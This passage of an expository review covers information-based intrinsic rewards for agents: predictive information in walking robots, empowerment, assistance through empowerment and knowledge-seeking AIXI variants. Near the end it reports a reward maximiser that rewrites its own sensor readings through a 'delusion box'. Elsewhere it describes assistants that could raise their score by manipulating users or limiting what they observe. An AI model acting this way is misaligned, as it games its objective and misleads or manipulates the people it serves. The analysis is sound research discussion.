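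With ξ = 1 only speed counts, and with ξ = 0 only information. At ξ = 0.75, halving the speed reduces the reward by about 65 per cent, while halving the information reduces it by about 29 per cent. (If the robot moves backwards, the reward is negative.)

The experiments used five values of ξ, with 30 runs each and about 30,000 updates per run. The robots with ξ = 0.75 were the fastest by mean, median and maximum. Those with ξ = 0.5 also did well, but they took longer to improve and were still getting faster when the runs stopped. With speed alone as the objective, some robots learned quickly, but more than half made no real progress. With ξ at 0 or 0.25, the robots did not walk fast.

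Montúfar and colleagues argue that the information term smooths the optimisation landscape, the surface that gives the reward for every setting of the controller. When the reward is speed alone, this surface has many local peaks, where any small change slows the robot even though much faster gaits exist. If gaits at those peaks have little predictive information and the best gaits have a lot, multiplying speed by predictive information flattens the poor peaks and keeps the best ones. In their data, speed and predictive information did tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.79.

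But that correlation includes runs in which both were part of the reward, and the landscape was sketched rather than measured. A more direct test would take robots stuck on a local peak and check whether adding the information term gets them off it. Montúfar and colleagues also did not compare predictive information with plain entropy, which had done as well or better in the earlier tests.

It is tempting to attribute the better result to multiplication, but they also tried a weighted sum on Svenja and report similar improvements. Three other differences seem more important:

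- **Difficulty.** In both papers the information term helped when the task reward alone often left the robot stuck. The earlier walking task was too easy to leave room for improvement.
- **The task itself.** Walking needs all joints in regular motion, which also produces predictive information. Balancing a pole needs stillness.
- **The point of comparison.** The earlier paper found its losses late in training, once robots without a bonus had caught up. Svenja's runs stopped after a fixed computing time, with many of the speed-only robots still stuck, so they do not show whether the bonus would eventually hold the robot back.

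The learning methods differed as well. Svenja's controller chose its actions at random from learned probabilities and estimated a gradient from the reward at each step, whereas the earlier controllers were deterministic and received one score per run. No experiment changed these factors one at a time. Montúfar and colleagues also mention a 2016 study by Schossau, Adami and Hintze, who multiplied rewards in the same way but evolved their agents in a simple two-dimensional world and found no substantial benefit from predictive information.

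The six-legged robots in the earlier paper received a bonus based on 20 random pairs of joints, and Svenja's bonus treated each sensor separately, so neither test used the mutual information of the whole body. Svenja's bonus could not detect coordination. The robot would get the same bonus as in a perfect gait if each joint swung regularly but out of step with the others. The coordination in Svenja's walk must therefore come from the speed reward and the body.

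### How people perceive these robots

If predictive information produces lively behaviour, people might find robots driven by it more engaging. Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* with a small physical robot, a rolling sphere with a head. Each of 16 participants spent about ten minutes with each of two versions. The adaptive version kept changing its controller by the time-local rule, while the reactive version used a fixed controller trained earlier by the same rule. Participants had to keep the robot from rolling off the open side of a table, and then rated it on standard questionnaires.

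No difference was statistically significant. On a scale where 0.3 counts as a medium effect and 0.5 as a large one, the results were:

| Rating | Higher for | Effect size r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Adaptive | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Perceived intelligence | Reactive | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Discomfort | Adaptive | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Competence | Neither | 0.09 | 0.80 |

With 16 people and a p-value of 0.24, the difference in perceived intelligence could easily be chance, but Scheunemann and colleagues treat it as real because of its size. They also call the result for warmth promising, but the largest effect was that the adaptive robot made people more uncomfortable. The robot tended to head for the open edge, which may have made it look foolish.

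*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with 24 participants and a wall around the whole table. The participants could nudge the robot with a wand and had to find out whether the two versions behaved differently. This time they rated the adaptive robot significantly higher on warmth, and the two versions appeared similarly competent.

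We can conclude little about predictive information itself from this result. Both controllers came from the same learning rule, so the study compares continued adaptation with none, and a robot that adapted by some other rule might seem just as warm. The adaptive robot also set the speed of its two motors directly, while the reactive one used the manufacturer's balancing software and partly different sensors. Scheunemann and colleagues consider the movements hard to tell apart by eye, but participants may have responded to small differences between them.

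### Total correlation and trajectory entropy

The experiments with walking, rolling and balancing robots are at least ten years old and small by current standards. Svenja's controller had fewer than 3,000 parameters, and the time-local rule has worked with a single layer of neurons, using sensors inside the body, not cameras. More recent methods train larger networks and use related quantities for a different purpose.

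You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, keep the task reward and add a bonus for total correlation, which extends mutual information to more than two variables:

total correlation = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Total correlation is the number of bits saved by recording a sequence as a whole instead of one item at a time. For n readings in the four-symbol example, it is 2n − 2 bits for policy C, n − 1 for policy R, and 0 for policies D and N. One-step predictive information gives the same ranking. But total correlation does not favor long loops. The slow tour of the ring gets about 2 bits per step in the long run, like C, although its predictive information over long windows is much higher than C's.

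You and colleagues apply the measure to the agent's actions and to a learned summary of each state. They aim for robustness, because an agent that moves in a regular, compressible pattern reacts less to irrelevant changes in its sensors. The time-local rule, by contrast, amplifies small disturbances. You and colleagues want the periodic movement that Marzen criticises. In simulated robot tasks, they report more periodic movement, better task performance, and more robustness to noise and to changes in the robot's dynamics than with soft actor-critic and several related methods.

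They cannot compute total correlation directly, so they maximise a lower bound. At each step, two models use the history to predict the next state summary and the next action. The bonus is the log probability that these models gave to what followed, minus its log probability under the encoder (the network that produces the summary) and the policy. If the policy acts on the summary, the average bonus is the negative of a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it cannot exceed 0. Total correlation is never negative, so the bound is very loose. An agent in the dark room, with the same summary and action at every step, reaches the maximum bonus. The bonus rewards consistency but not variety, and the task reward is what makes the robot move.

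Trajectory-entropy reinforcement learning, another method from 2025, also keeps a task reward and penalises the entropy of the agent's sequence of actions. This is nearly the opposite of the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied paths. Without the task reward, an agent that repeats one action in the dark would again receive the lowest penalty.

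## Mutual information between actions and later sensations

Suppose the ring in the four-symbol example is a conveyor belt that carries the agent one cell clockwise at every step, whatever the agent does. The sensor produces the same records as under policy C, with the same 2 bits of predictive information, but the agent has no influence on them. The mutual information between actions and later readings distinguishes walking from being carried. It is always 0 on the conveyor belt, because the readings contain no information about what the agent did.

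### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treat the world as a communication line. The agent sends a sequence of actions, and the sensor receives whatever the world makes of it. Empowerment is the capacity of this line, the largest amount of information that the agent could send through it:

Eₙ(w) = max I(A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁; Sₙ | w).

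Here w is the starting state, n is the number of actions, and Sₙ is the reading after the last action. The maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions.

An agent that can see a lamp and has two buttons, "on" and "off", has an empowerment of 1 bit if the buttons always work. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits. An agent with a hundred buttons that have no visible effect has an empowerment of 0 bits.

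When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. It is 0 in the dark room and the noise room because actions there don't affect the readings. On the ring, the agent can reach any of three cells in one step, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In two steps it can reach any of the four cells, which gives 2 bits. Longer action sequences don't increase empowerment further because the sensor has only four symbols.

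The condition on w is essential because, without it, a random starting cell makes the next reading equally likely to be any symbol after any action, and the mutual information on the ring falls to 0. Belikov warns against another similar measure, the mutual information between the action and the current state. An agent that always turns left in one room and right in another scores highly on it even if turning has no effect.

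Klyubin and colleagues wanted a goal that any organism could use, whatever its body and surroundings. They point out that people seek money and status before they know how they will use them, and that players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. As the phrase "all else being equal" in the title indicates, empowerment is a rule of thumb for an agent with no better reason to choose one action over another.

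### Boxes, mazes and predators

Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of an agent on an infinite grid. At each step the agent can stay or move to one of four neighbouring cells, and it senses its position. On an empty grid it can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits everywhere. If the grid contains a box that the agent cannot move, the box blocks some paths, and empowerment near it drops to as little as log₂ 58 ≈ 5.86 bits because the agent can reach only 58 cells.

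A box that the agent can push instead raises empowerment, to as much as 7.79 bits near the box (more than 200 distinguishable outcomes), because the box's final position now counts as part of the result. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore avoid the fixed box and approach the movable one, although neither box appears in the formula. If the sensor does not show the movable box, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere.

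In a maze of ten by ten cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues expect empowerment and average distance to diverge if a predator enters the maze. A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is 0. This gives the agent a reason to survive, much as absorbing states do in the maximum occupancy principle. In all these cases, Klyubin and colleagues calculated maps of empowerment values, but no agent acted on them.

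### Potential and actual influence

Empowerment is a property of a place and a body, and it does not depend on what the agent actually does. An agent that wants to act on it can do so in two ways, as Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, point out. It can create as much mutual information as possible with its own actions, or it can move to states of high capacity. Each version gives a policy functional:

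- Created information is Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | wₜ), computed for the agent's own policy.
- Visited empowerment is Σ γᵗ E₁(wₜ), which adds up the capacity of the states along the way.

The four-symbol example shows how far they can differ. The values are in bits, for one decision and for two in a row:

| Policy | Empowerment, one step | Created, one step | Empowerment, two steps | Created, two steps |
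|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (dark room) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N (noise room) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (clockwise) | 1.58 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R (random walk) | 1.58 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring, three actions at random | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.98 |

Policy C creates no information because it has only one action, so an observer learns nothing from seeing its effect. Both objectives rank the ring above the two rooms, so an agent that follows either one avoids both darkness and noise. Neither objective rewards useless actions. The nine idle buttons that attracted the path-entropy agent are worth 0 bits, while the field with four destinations is worth 2 bits. Mutual information is the action entropy minus the uncertainty about the action that remains after the next reading, and for idle buttons all of the uncertainty remains.

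Both objectives require little of the agent once it is in a good place. Visited empowerment is 15.8 bits at γ = 0.9 for any behaviour on the ring, including standing still. Created information favours random choice among actions with different results, and it is zero for purposeful behaviour such as C's tour. Belikov notes that the agent may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states.

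Estimating capacity also requires more experience than following a policy does. One-step empowerment on the ring depends only on δ(s′ | s, a), but an agent that always steps right never observes the effects of "left" and "stay", so it cannot determine that its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

### Computing empowerment

In small worlds, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the best distribution over action sequences. Leibfried and colleagues set it out as an alternation between two calculations:

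1. Start with any distribution that gives every sequence some probability.
2. For every sequence a and result s′, compute q(a | s′), the probability that a was the cause of s′.
3. Average log₂ q(a | s′) over the possible results of a, and make the new probability of a proportional to 2 to the power of that average. Sequences with results that are easy to trace back become more probable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. After N rounds the error is at most of the order of 1/N.

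On the ring there are nine sequences of two actions. Three of them end in the starting cell and two in each of the other cells, so choosing among them with equal probability gives only 1.98 bits of mutual information. In step 2, q is 1/3 for the three sequences that end in the starting cell and 1/2 for the others. Step 3 turns these values into probabilities of 1/12 and 1/8. Each cell then has a probability of 1/4, so the agent reaches the full 2 bits after one round. Channels with noise usually need more rounds.

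The number of sequences limits this method. With three actions there are about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty steps. For larger worlds Belikov describes a lower bound that needs only an inverse model, a network q(a | s, s′) that guesses which action led from one state to the next. The agent receives the reward

log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(s; a)

at every step. Its average cannot exceed the created information, which in turn cannot exceed the one-step empowerment. The first gap is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the actions and the model's guesses, so training the model tightens the bound.

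Under policy R, a trained model assigns probability 1 to each step the agent took, so the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. An untrained model that always assigns probability ½ to both left and right gives 0 bits, as does any well-calibrated model in the dark room. Belikov prefers an inverse model to one that predicts the next state because a transition usually has few possible causes, while a state can have many possible successors. A simple predictor would predict a state in the middle of those successors, which the agent may never reach.

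### Empowerment together with a reward

Leibfried and colleagues add empowerment to an external reward in two ways. Their "empowered actor-critic" maximises a weighted sum of the reward and the information that its actions create. The other method first learns a policy for creating information, then gives a second agent a bonus for visiting states where that policy creates a lot of it. Both methods consider one action at a time and rely on the discounted sum to favour states from which the agent can reach many others. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the optimal values of the weighted sum are unique and that repeated updates converge to them.

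The first test of the method used a grid with two rooms and a door. Without any reward, the values were highest in the middle of the rooms and at the door, and lowest near walls, in a dead end and at the goal. The goal had a low value because reaching it ended the run, so in this world the empowerment term works against the task.

The main experiments used simulated bodies, with ten runs per setting, and compared the two methods with soft actor-critic and two older algorithms. Both methods learned faster at the start in three pendulum tasks. The empowered actor-critic was also clearly ahead early in training on the ant, and the bonus helped soft actor-critic on a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Neither method consistently beat soft actor-critic. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that a task may assign high rewards to states with little empowerment, and propose changing the balance between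 reward and empowerment during training.

The comparison favours the new methods in two ways. The main graphs show the best average score reached so far, which cannot fall even if the agent later gets worse. The new methods also learn a model of how the body responds to actions, which the competing methods lack.

### Directed information and plasticity

In Klyubin and colleagues' definition, the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Most agents react to what they observe, so ordinary mutual information also includes the influence of observations on actions. For example, an agent in the noise room might choose "left" after symbols 1 and 2 and "right" after symbols 3 and 4. Its actions would share 1 bit per step with the readings without affecting them.

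Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. If the agent acts before each reading, the flow from actions to readings is

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information about reading i that the actions so far provide beyond the earlier readings. In the noise room, every term is 0. The flow in the other direction, from the earlier readings to the next action, is 1 bit per step after the first.

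Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this reverse flow the agent's plasticity. They define it relative to a set of environments, and take the environment in which the flow is largest. They also generalise directed information so that it can run from any stretch of time to any other, which allows them to measure plasticity in the middle of learning. For actions from step a to b and readings from step c to d, their quantity is

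Σ I(Aₐ, …, A_min(b,i); Sᵢ | A₁, …, Aₐ₋₁, S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁),

with i running from the larger of a and c up to d. The conditions remove influences from before the chosen stretch. An early action might otherwise determine both a later action and a later reading, which would make it look as if one caused the other.

The agent and the environment are both rules that turn a history into the next symbol. Swapping their roles turns plasticity into empowerment, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players who observe each other's bets. A player with more chips can choose from more bets, which makes that player more empowered and gives the opponent more to respond to.

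The same paper derives a tension between the two quantities. Over the same two stretches of time, the flows in both directions add up to the total mutual information between actions and readings, given the past. This total cannot exceed the number of bits in the smaller record. For example, ten choices among three actions hold at most 15.8 bits, so the two flows together cannot exceed that. If the agent's own free choices account for all the bits in the record, none of its actions can respond to the readings.

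Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end, the light turns on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn the most about chance events there. The lever becomes more reliable from room to room, until the mouse has full control of the light at the right end.

The trade-off may be mild in practice. It applies only to flows that occur during the same period, so an agent can learn first and act later. An agent that uses only a small part of its capacity can also increase both flows at once.

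Abel and colleagues note that, under this definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its past actions already determine what it will observe. An agent that explores an unfamiliar maze and learns the way out would not count as plastic if the maze and the starting point are fixed. The researchers suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory or internal state instead. This change would also affect their speculation that a system is an agent only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. Under the current definition, no system in a fully deterministic world could meet that condition.

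### When prediction and control lead to the same behaviour

In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) asks when an agent that predicts its world well can also control it well, and when the reverse holds. The paper is a working draft, and a language model proposed theorem statements and drafted candidate proofs, but the results relevant here have proofs short enough for a reader to check.

Csaky's conditions for agreement are demanding. The hidden facts that matter must be recoverable from the agent's record, and those facts and the future observations must determine each other. The agent must also be able to set whatever it controls to any possible value, and its sensors must register the result without loss. When these conditions hold, prediction and control both reach their maximum.

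If the conditions hold only partly, what matters is how much the difference between two objectives varies across the available policies. Scale two objectives I and J to run from 0 to 1, and let Ω be the largest value of I − J minus the smallest. A policy that is best for I then loses at most Ω on J. To see why, let u be the best policy for I and v the best for J. The loss J(v) − J(u) equals

[J(v) − I(v)] + [I(v) − I(u)] + [I(u) − J(u)].

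The middle bracket cannot be positive, and the other two add up to at most Ω. A small difference at the chosen policy does not guarantee that the agent chose well, because the difference may be large at the policy it should have chosen.

Predictive information and created information fail this test in the four-symbol example. As a share of the best score among the four policies, C scores 1 for prediction and 0 for created information, while R scores ½ and 1. The prediction share minus the created-information share ranges from 1 for C to −½ for R, so Ω is 1.5 and the theorem gives no guarantee. An agent that chooses C for its predictability does in fact score 0 on created information.

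#### A distractor that the agent can set

A television with a remote control still attracts an empowerment maximiser, although noise no longer does. In Csaky's example, the world contains a hidden 4-bit code and an unrelated 8-bit register that the agent can set as it likes. The register offers 8 bits of empowerment, so the agent spends its time setting it and never inspects the code. When the agent later needs the code, it can only guess, and is right one time in sixteen. A larger register would attract the agent more strongly, even though it would be no more useful.

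Csaky's alternative discourages control over a variable unless changing it would improve the agent's later evidence about the code or its success at a task. An agent with this objective inspects the code and is right every time. This result was calculated exactly for a world built to mislead the agent that uses plain empowerment, so it illustrates the flaw in plain empowerment but is weak evidence of how the alternative would perform elsewhere. The designer must also state in advance which hidden facts matter, a choice that plain empowerment was meant to avoid.

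Prediction objectives also allow a shortcut, because an agent that can erase the code can predict the code's final value perfectly without learning what it was originally. Csaky gives the example of a language agent that makes a user's next answer predictable by forcing the user to choose from a few options instead of finding out what the user wants.

#### A display that hides the state

Control over observations can also differ from control over the world. Suppose the ring's sensor shows only whether the cell number is odd or even. The agent can still reach three cells in one step and four in two, so it has 1.58 and 2 bits of control over its position, but its empowerment, measured at the sensor, is 1 bit in both cases. Similarly, the agent in Klyubin and colleagues' grid can push the unseen box anywhere, but doing so does not increase its empowerment.

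If actions affect the sensor only through the world, an agent's empowerment over its sensor readings cannot exceed its control over the world's state. This limit does not apply when the agent can change a reading directly. A robot that can write to its own display could have high empowerment over its readings without moving anything in the room. Csaky therefore proposes counting only the control that passes through a change in the world.

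### Increasing another agent's empowerment

An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, a 2020 paper by Du and colleagues, proposed that the assistant instead maximise the person's empowerment, so that the person can do more of whatever they want. They estimated empowerment from the spread of final states in random simulated runs, which becomes difficult in large worlds.

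*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the capacity with "effective empowerment", the information that the person's actual behaviour creates:

E[ Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; W⁺ | wₜ) ],

where Aₜ is the person's action and W⁺ is the state at a random later time. As in the random stop behind the discounted entropies, each further step has a probability of γ.

The assistant learns to estimate this quantity by telling true pairs of present and later states from mismatched ones. It makes one estimate with the person's action and one without. The difference between their scores approximates the logarithm of the factor by which the action raised the probability of the later state. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns by soft actor-critic.

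In one test, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method and Du and colleagues' method eventually performed equally well, although the new method learned more slowly. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The other test used Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. The human player was a program trained to imitate people. Average scores were:

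| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Inferring the person's reward did no better than random help in the Coordination Ring and much worse in the Cramped Room, so the test does not show that empowerment would beat a competent attempt to infer goals. In one recorded game, the assistant followed the human player's lead. It waited for the player to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although finishing a second, nearly full pot might have been quicker.

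The paper also proves that, for a sufficiently far-sighted objective, the square root of effective empowerment, multiplied by a constant, is a lower bound on the person's average reward. The average is over all possible goals, with rewards distributed uniformly over the states, and the proof assumes that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Because the bound applies to an average, it does not guarantee reward for any particular goal. The paper gives the example of a couple who want a child. Having a child would leave them with fewer places to go on holiday, so an assistant that protected their options might hinder them.

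If the objective uses the person's actual behaviour, someone who always does the same thing in the same situation creates no information, like policy C, however much the assistant helps. The assistant could raise its score by steering the person into situations where they act erratically and their actions have visible effects. Experiments with a simulated player cannot settle whether this would happen with people.

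The assistant must also be able to observe the person's actions. The paper acknowledges that an assistant that can restrict what it observes may be able to raise its reward without helping. When several people are present, someone has to decide whose empowerment counts. The paper adds that reversing the reward's sign would produce an agent that works to reduce a chosen person's influence, such as a political opponent's.

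## Information gained about the environment

Empowerment and the entropies use the true probabilities of the world, so an agent gets the same score whether or not it knows how its world works. An agent that doesn't know can aim to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. The expected reduction is called the information gain.

### Hypotheses, weights and AIXI

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis ν assigns a probability ν(s | h, a) to the next reading s, given the history h and the action a. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight w(ν), which is its probability that ν is true. Its own prediction is the weighted mixture

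ξ(s | h, a) = Σ w(ν) ν(s | h, a).

After each reading, the agent uses Bayes' rule to multiply the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(s | h, a)/ξ(s | h, a). A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the reading a higher probability than the mixture ξ did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent agent, uses such a mixture to pursue external reward. The mixture includes every computable environment, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment that needs ten more bits starts out about a thousand times less probable. AIXI considers all possible future actions and readings and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture. No computer can run it, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

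AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that it can therefore behave suboptimally, and that a bad choice of starting weights can make it perform poorly forever. For example, an agent that starts out 99 per cent sure that all the squares around it are traps stays where it is and never learns that they are harmless.

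### Three knowledge-seeking agents

In 2011 Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed the reward and proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Aslanides and colleagues describe three versions, which differ from the reward maximiser only in what they value:

- The Square agent values a record of readings at minus the probability that the mixture gave it.
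- The Shannon agent values a record at minus the logarithm of that probability.
- The Kullback-Leibler agent values a reading at the entropy of the weights before it minus their entropy afterwards.

The first two agents want readings that the mixture considered improbable, whatever the reason. The third wants its weights to become more certain.

A single reading can make the agent less certain. Suppose it considers hypothesis A nine times as probable as B, and then receives a reading that is nine times as probable under B as under A. The odds are now even, so the entropy of the weights has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, and the Kullback-Leibler agent's gain is −0.53 bits. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) uses the divergence of the new weights from the old ones, which is never negative and equals 0.74 bits here. The two measures are equal when averaged over the readings the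 agent expects.

That average is a mutual information. Write Θ for the unknown environment. Given the history and the chosen action, the expected gain from one reading is

H(Θ) − H(Θ | S) = I(Θ; S) = H(S) − H(S | Θ).

The Shannon agent expects to receive H(S), the entropy of the reading under the mixture. The Kullback-Leibler agent subtracts H(S | Θ) from this entropy, which is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the environment.

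The expected gain also equals Σ w(ν) D(ν ‖ ξ), the average divergence of the hypotheses from the mixture, which gives the agent its name. The weights w(ν) must be those from before the reading. Aslanides and colleagues mistakenly print the formula with the weights from after the reading.

### Two hypotheses and two actions

Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely. The action "toss" shows the result of a fair coin under both. The action "read" shows a label, which is 1 under A and 2 under B. The values in bits are:

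| Action | Entropy of the reading | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Shannon agent expects 1 bit from either action and the Square agent expects −½ from either, so both are indifferent. Only the Kullback-Leibler agent prefers to read the label. If a fair four-sided die replaces the coin, the Shannon agent expects 2 bits from each throw, so it throws the die at every step and never finds out which hypothesis is true.

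By the chain rule, the expected gains over a whole run add up to the mutual information between the environment and all the readings. This sum cannot exceed the entropy of the starting weights, which is 1 bit here. After the Kullback-Leibler agent reads the label once, it has no more information to gain, so its objective rates all actions equally. But an agent with an entropy objective can keep scoring at the same rate forever.

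We can score the policies in the four-symbol example only after specifying what the agent doesn't know. If it knows everything about that world, all four policies score 0. If it doesn't know whether "right" means clockwise or anticlockwise, policy C, which always chooses "right", and policy R each gain 1 bit on their first move and nothing afterwards, while D and N gain nothing.

The noise room is attractive if the agent doesn't know how often each of the four symbols appears there. The frequencies sum to 1, so only three are independent, and the agent's total gain after n readings grows roughly as (3/2) log₂ n. Bialek and colleagues found the same growth rate for the predictive information of a rule with three unknown parameters. The nth reading adds about 2.2/n bits, or about 0.02 bits at the hundredth. The noise therefore loses its attraction for this agent, whereas the Shannon agent goes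 on receiving about 2 bits per reading.

The formula takes the agent's actions as given, so acting at random does not in itself raise the agent's score. The formula also doesn't distinguish important facts from trivial ones, so a list of 1,000 random digits scores far higher than a 1-bit warning about a fire.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent that plans only one step ahead can miss information that takes several steps to reach. If a label is behind a door, opening the door may provide no information by itself, so the agent has no reason to open it. An agent that plans two steps ahead opens the door and reads the label.

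Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the agent a finite lifetime and sum the information it gains over that lifetime. The alternative is to discount future gains, which favours small gains soon over larger ones later. AIXI's prior requires some limit of this kind because its entropy is infinite and therefore doesn't bound the total gain.

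### What the agents are guaranteed to learn

In a deterministic environment, the hypothesis and the actions determine every reading, so H(S | Θ) is 0 and the Shannon agent's expected entropy equals the information gain. Leike and Hutter report that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal for all deterministic computable environments. This means that, with probability 1, the value of each agent's behaviour, by its own measure, approaches the best it could achieve.

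In stochastic environments, entropy does not equal information gain, so the Shannon agent no longer has an incentive to distinguish one environment from another. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, prove that the Kullback-Leibler agent still learns its environment, including what would have happened if it had taken other actions. AIXI, by contrast, generally learns only the value of the policy it follows.

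The Shannon agent can score a useless action above a useful one even in environments without ordinary noise. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing readings, so the probabilities of the next reading can add up to less than 1. In an example by Leike and Hutter, one action tells two environments apart but produces a reading only one time in ten. The other produces a reading half the time, always the same one. If the agent computes −Σ ξ log₂ ξ from these incomplete probabilities, it scores the useful action at 0.43 bits and the useless one at 0.5 bits. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 changes the scores to 1 bit and 0 bits.

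An agent that maximises reward can also explore to gain information. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, normally maximises expected reward under its mixture. When the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it switches to the Kullback-Leibler policy for a stretch long enough to cover nearly all of the discount weight. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that its average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches 0. This result holds only if the length of the stretches grows more slowly than the agent's age. With a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99, the agent always looks equally far ahead, so the condition is met.

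### Limits on computation

Like AIXI, these agents cannot be computed exactly when their hypotheses include every computable environment. Leike and Hutter ask whether a computer could approximate them. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has.

Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite lifetime, the Shannon and Kullback-Leibler agents have limit-computable policies that are arbitrarily close to optimal. Their result for exactly optimal policies is weaker. Such a policy is limit computable if the program can consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. They don't expect anyone to improve on this result.

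The difference arises because, when two actions are equally good, the order of their estimated values can keep switching forever, so the program's choice never settles. A program that is allowed a small loss can keep one action until the other's estimate is higher by a fixed margin, which happens only finitely often.

Leike and Hutter obtained the same result earlier for near-optimal versions of AIXI, so dropping the reward does not change this barrier. They also constructed a limit-computable variant of BayesExp that keeps its guarantee. None of these results bounds computation time.

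### Grid worlds with noise

Practical tests need small sets of hypotheses. Aslanides and colleagues tested the agents on ten-by-ten grids with walls and one dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. Each agent sensed only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls and any reward it received, and planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps carry only about 6 per cent of the total weight, so all the agents planned much less far ahead than the theory assumes.

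The first set of hypotheses assumed a known map and left only the dispenser's position unknown. Once an agent found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn. The dispenser's irregular rewards were then the only source of entropy, so the Square and Shannon agents stayed there. The Kullback-Leibler agent wandered at random and explored slightly more of the grid, but only because of how the program broke ties.

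In the second set, the agent had separate beliefs about each tile and didn't know the map. All three agents explored more, and the Kullback-Leibler agent explored much more than the other two. In one run it found the dispenser by step 36, ignored the reward, and had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward.

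*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis behind this software, also included a tile that produced random readings. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and stayed at the noisy tile, while the Kullback-Leibler agent explored normally. Its hypotheses differed only in the dispenser's position, so from the start it could learn nothing from the noisy tile. A harder test would require the agent to learn the tile's statistics first.

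In Aslanides's thesis, the Square and Shannon agents collected significantly more reward than an agent that was trying to maximise it, in one grid with a known map. They were drawn to the dispenser because it gave reward irregularly, which explains why they collected much at all, but Aslanides had no good explanation for why they did better than the reward maximiser.

### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own sensor readings may be able to satisfy its objective without doing anything in the world. Ring and Orseau study this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using an imaginary "delusion box" between the world and the sensor. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box uses to turn the reading from the world into the one the agent receives.

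They compare four agents built on the same plan as AIXI. The reward maximiser programs the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of ½ without the box, it does so at the latest when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a fixed goal shows itself the readings that count as success. An agent that wants to predict its next reading correctly shows itself something easy to predict. (Predictive information would give no credit for a constant reading, but the box could display a long loop instead.)

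The fourth agent is a Square-type knowledge seeker in a world without noise. Its goal is a record that rules out as many environments as possible. When the agent writes its own readings, every environment with a working box produces the same ones, so the agent can tell these environments apart only by letting the world's own readings through. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, and that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

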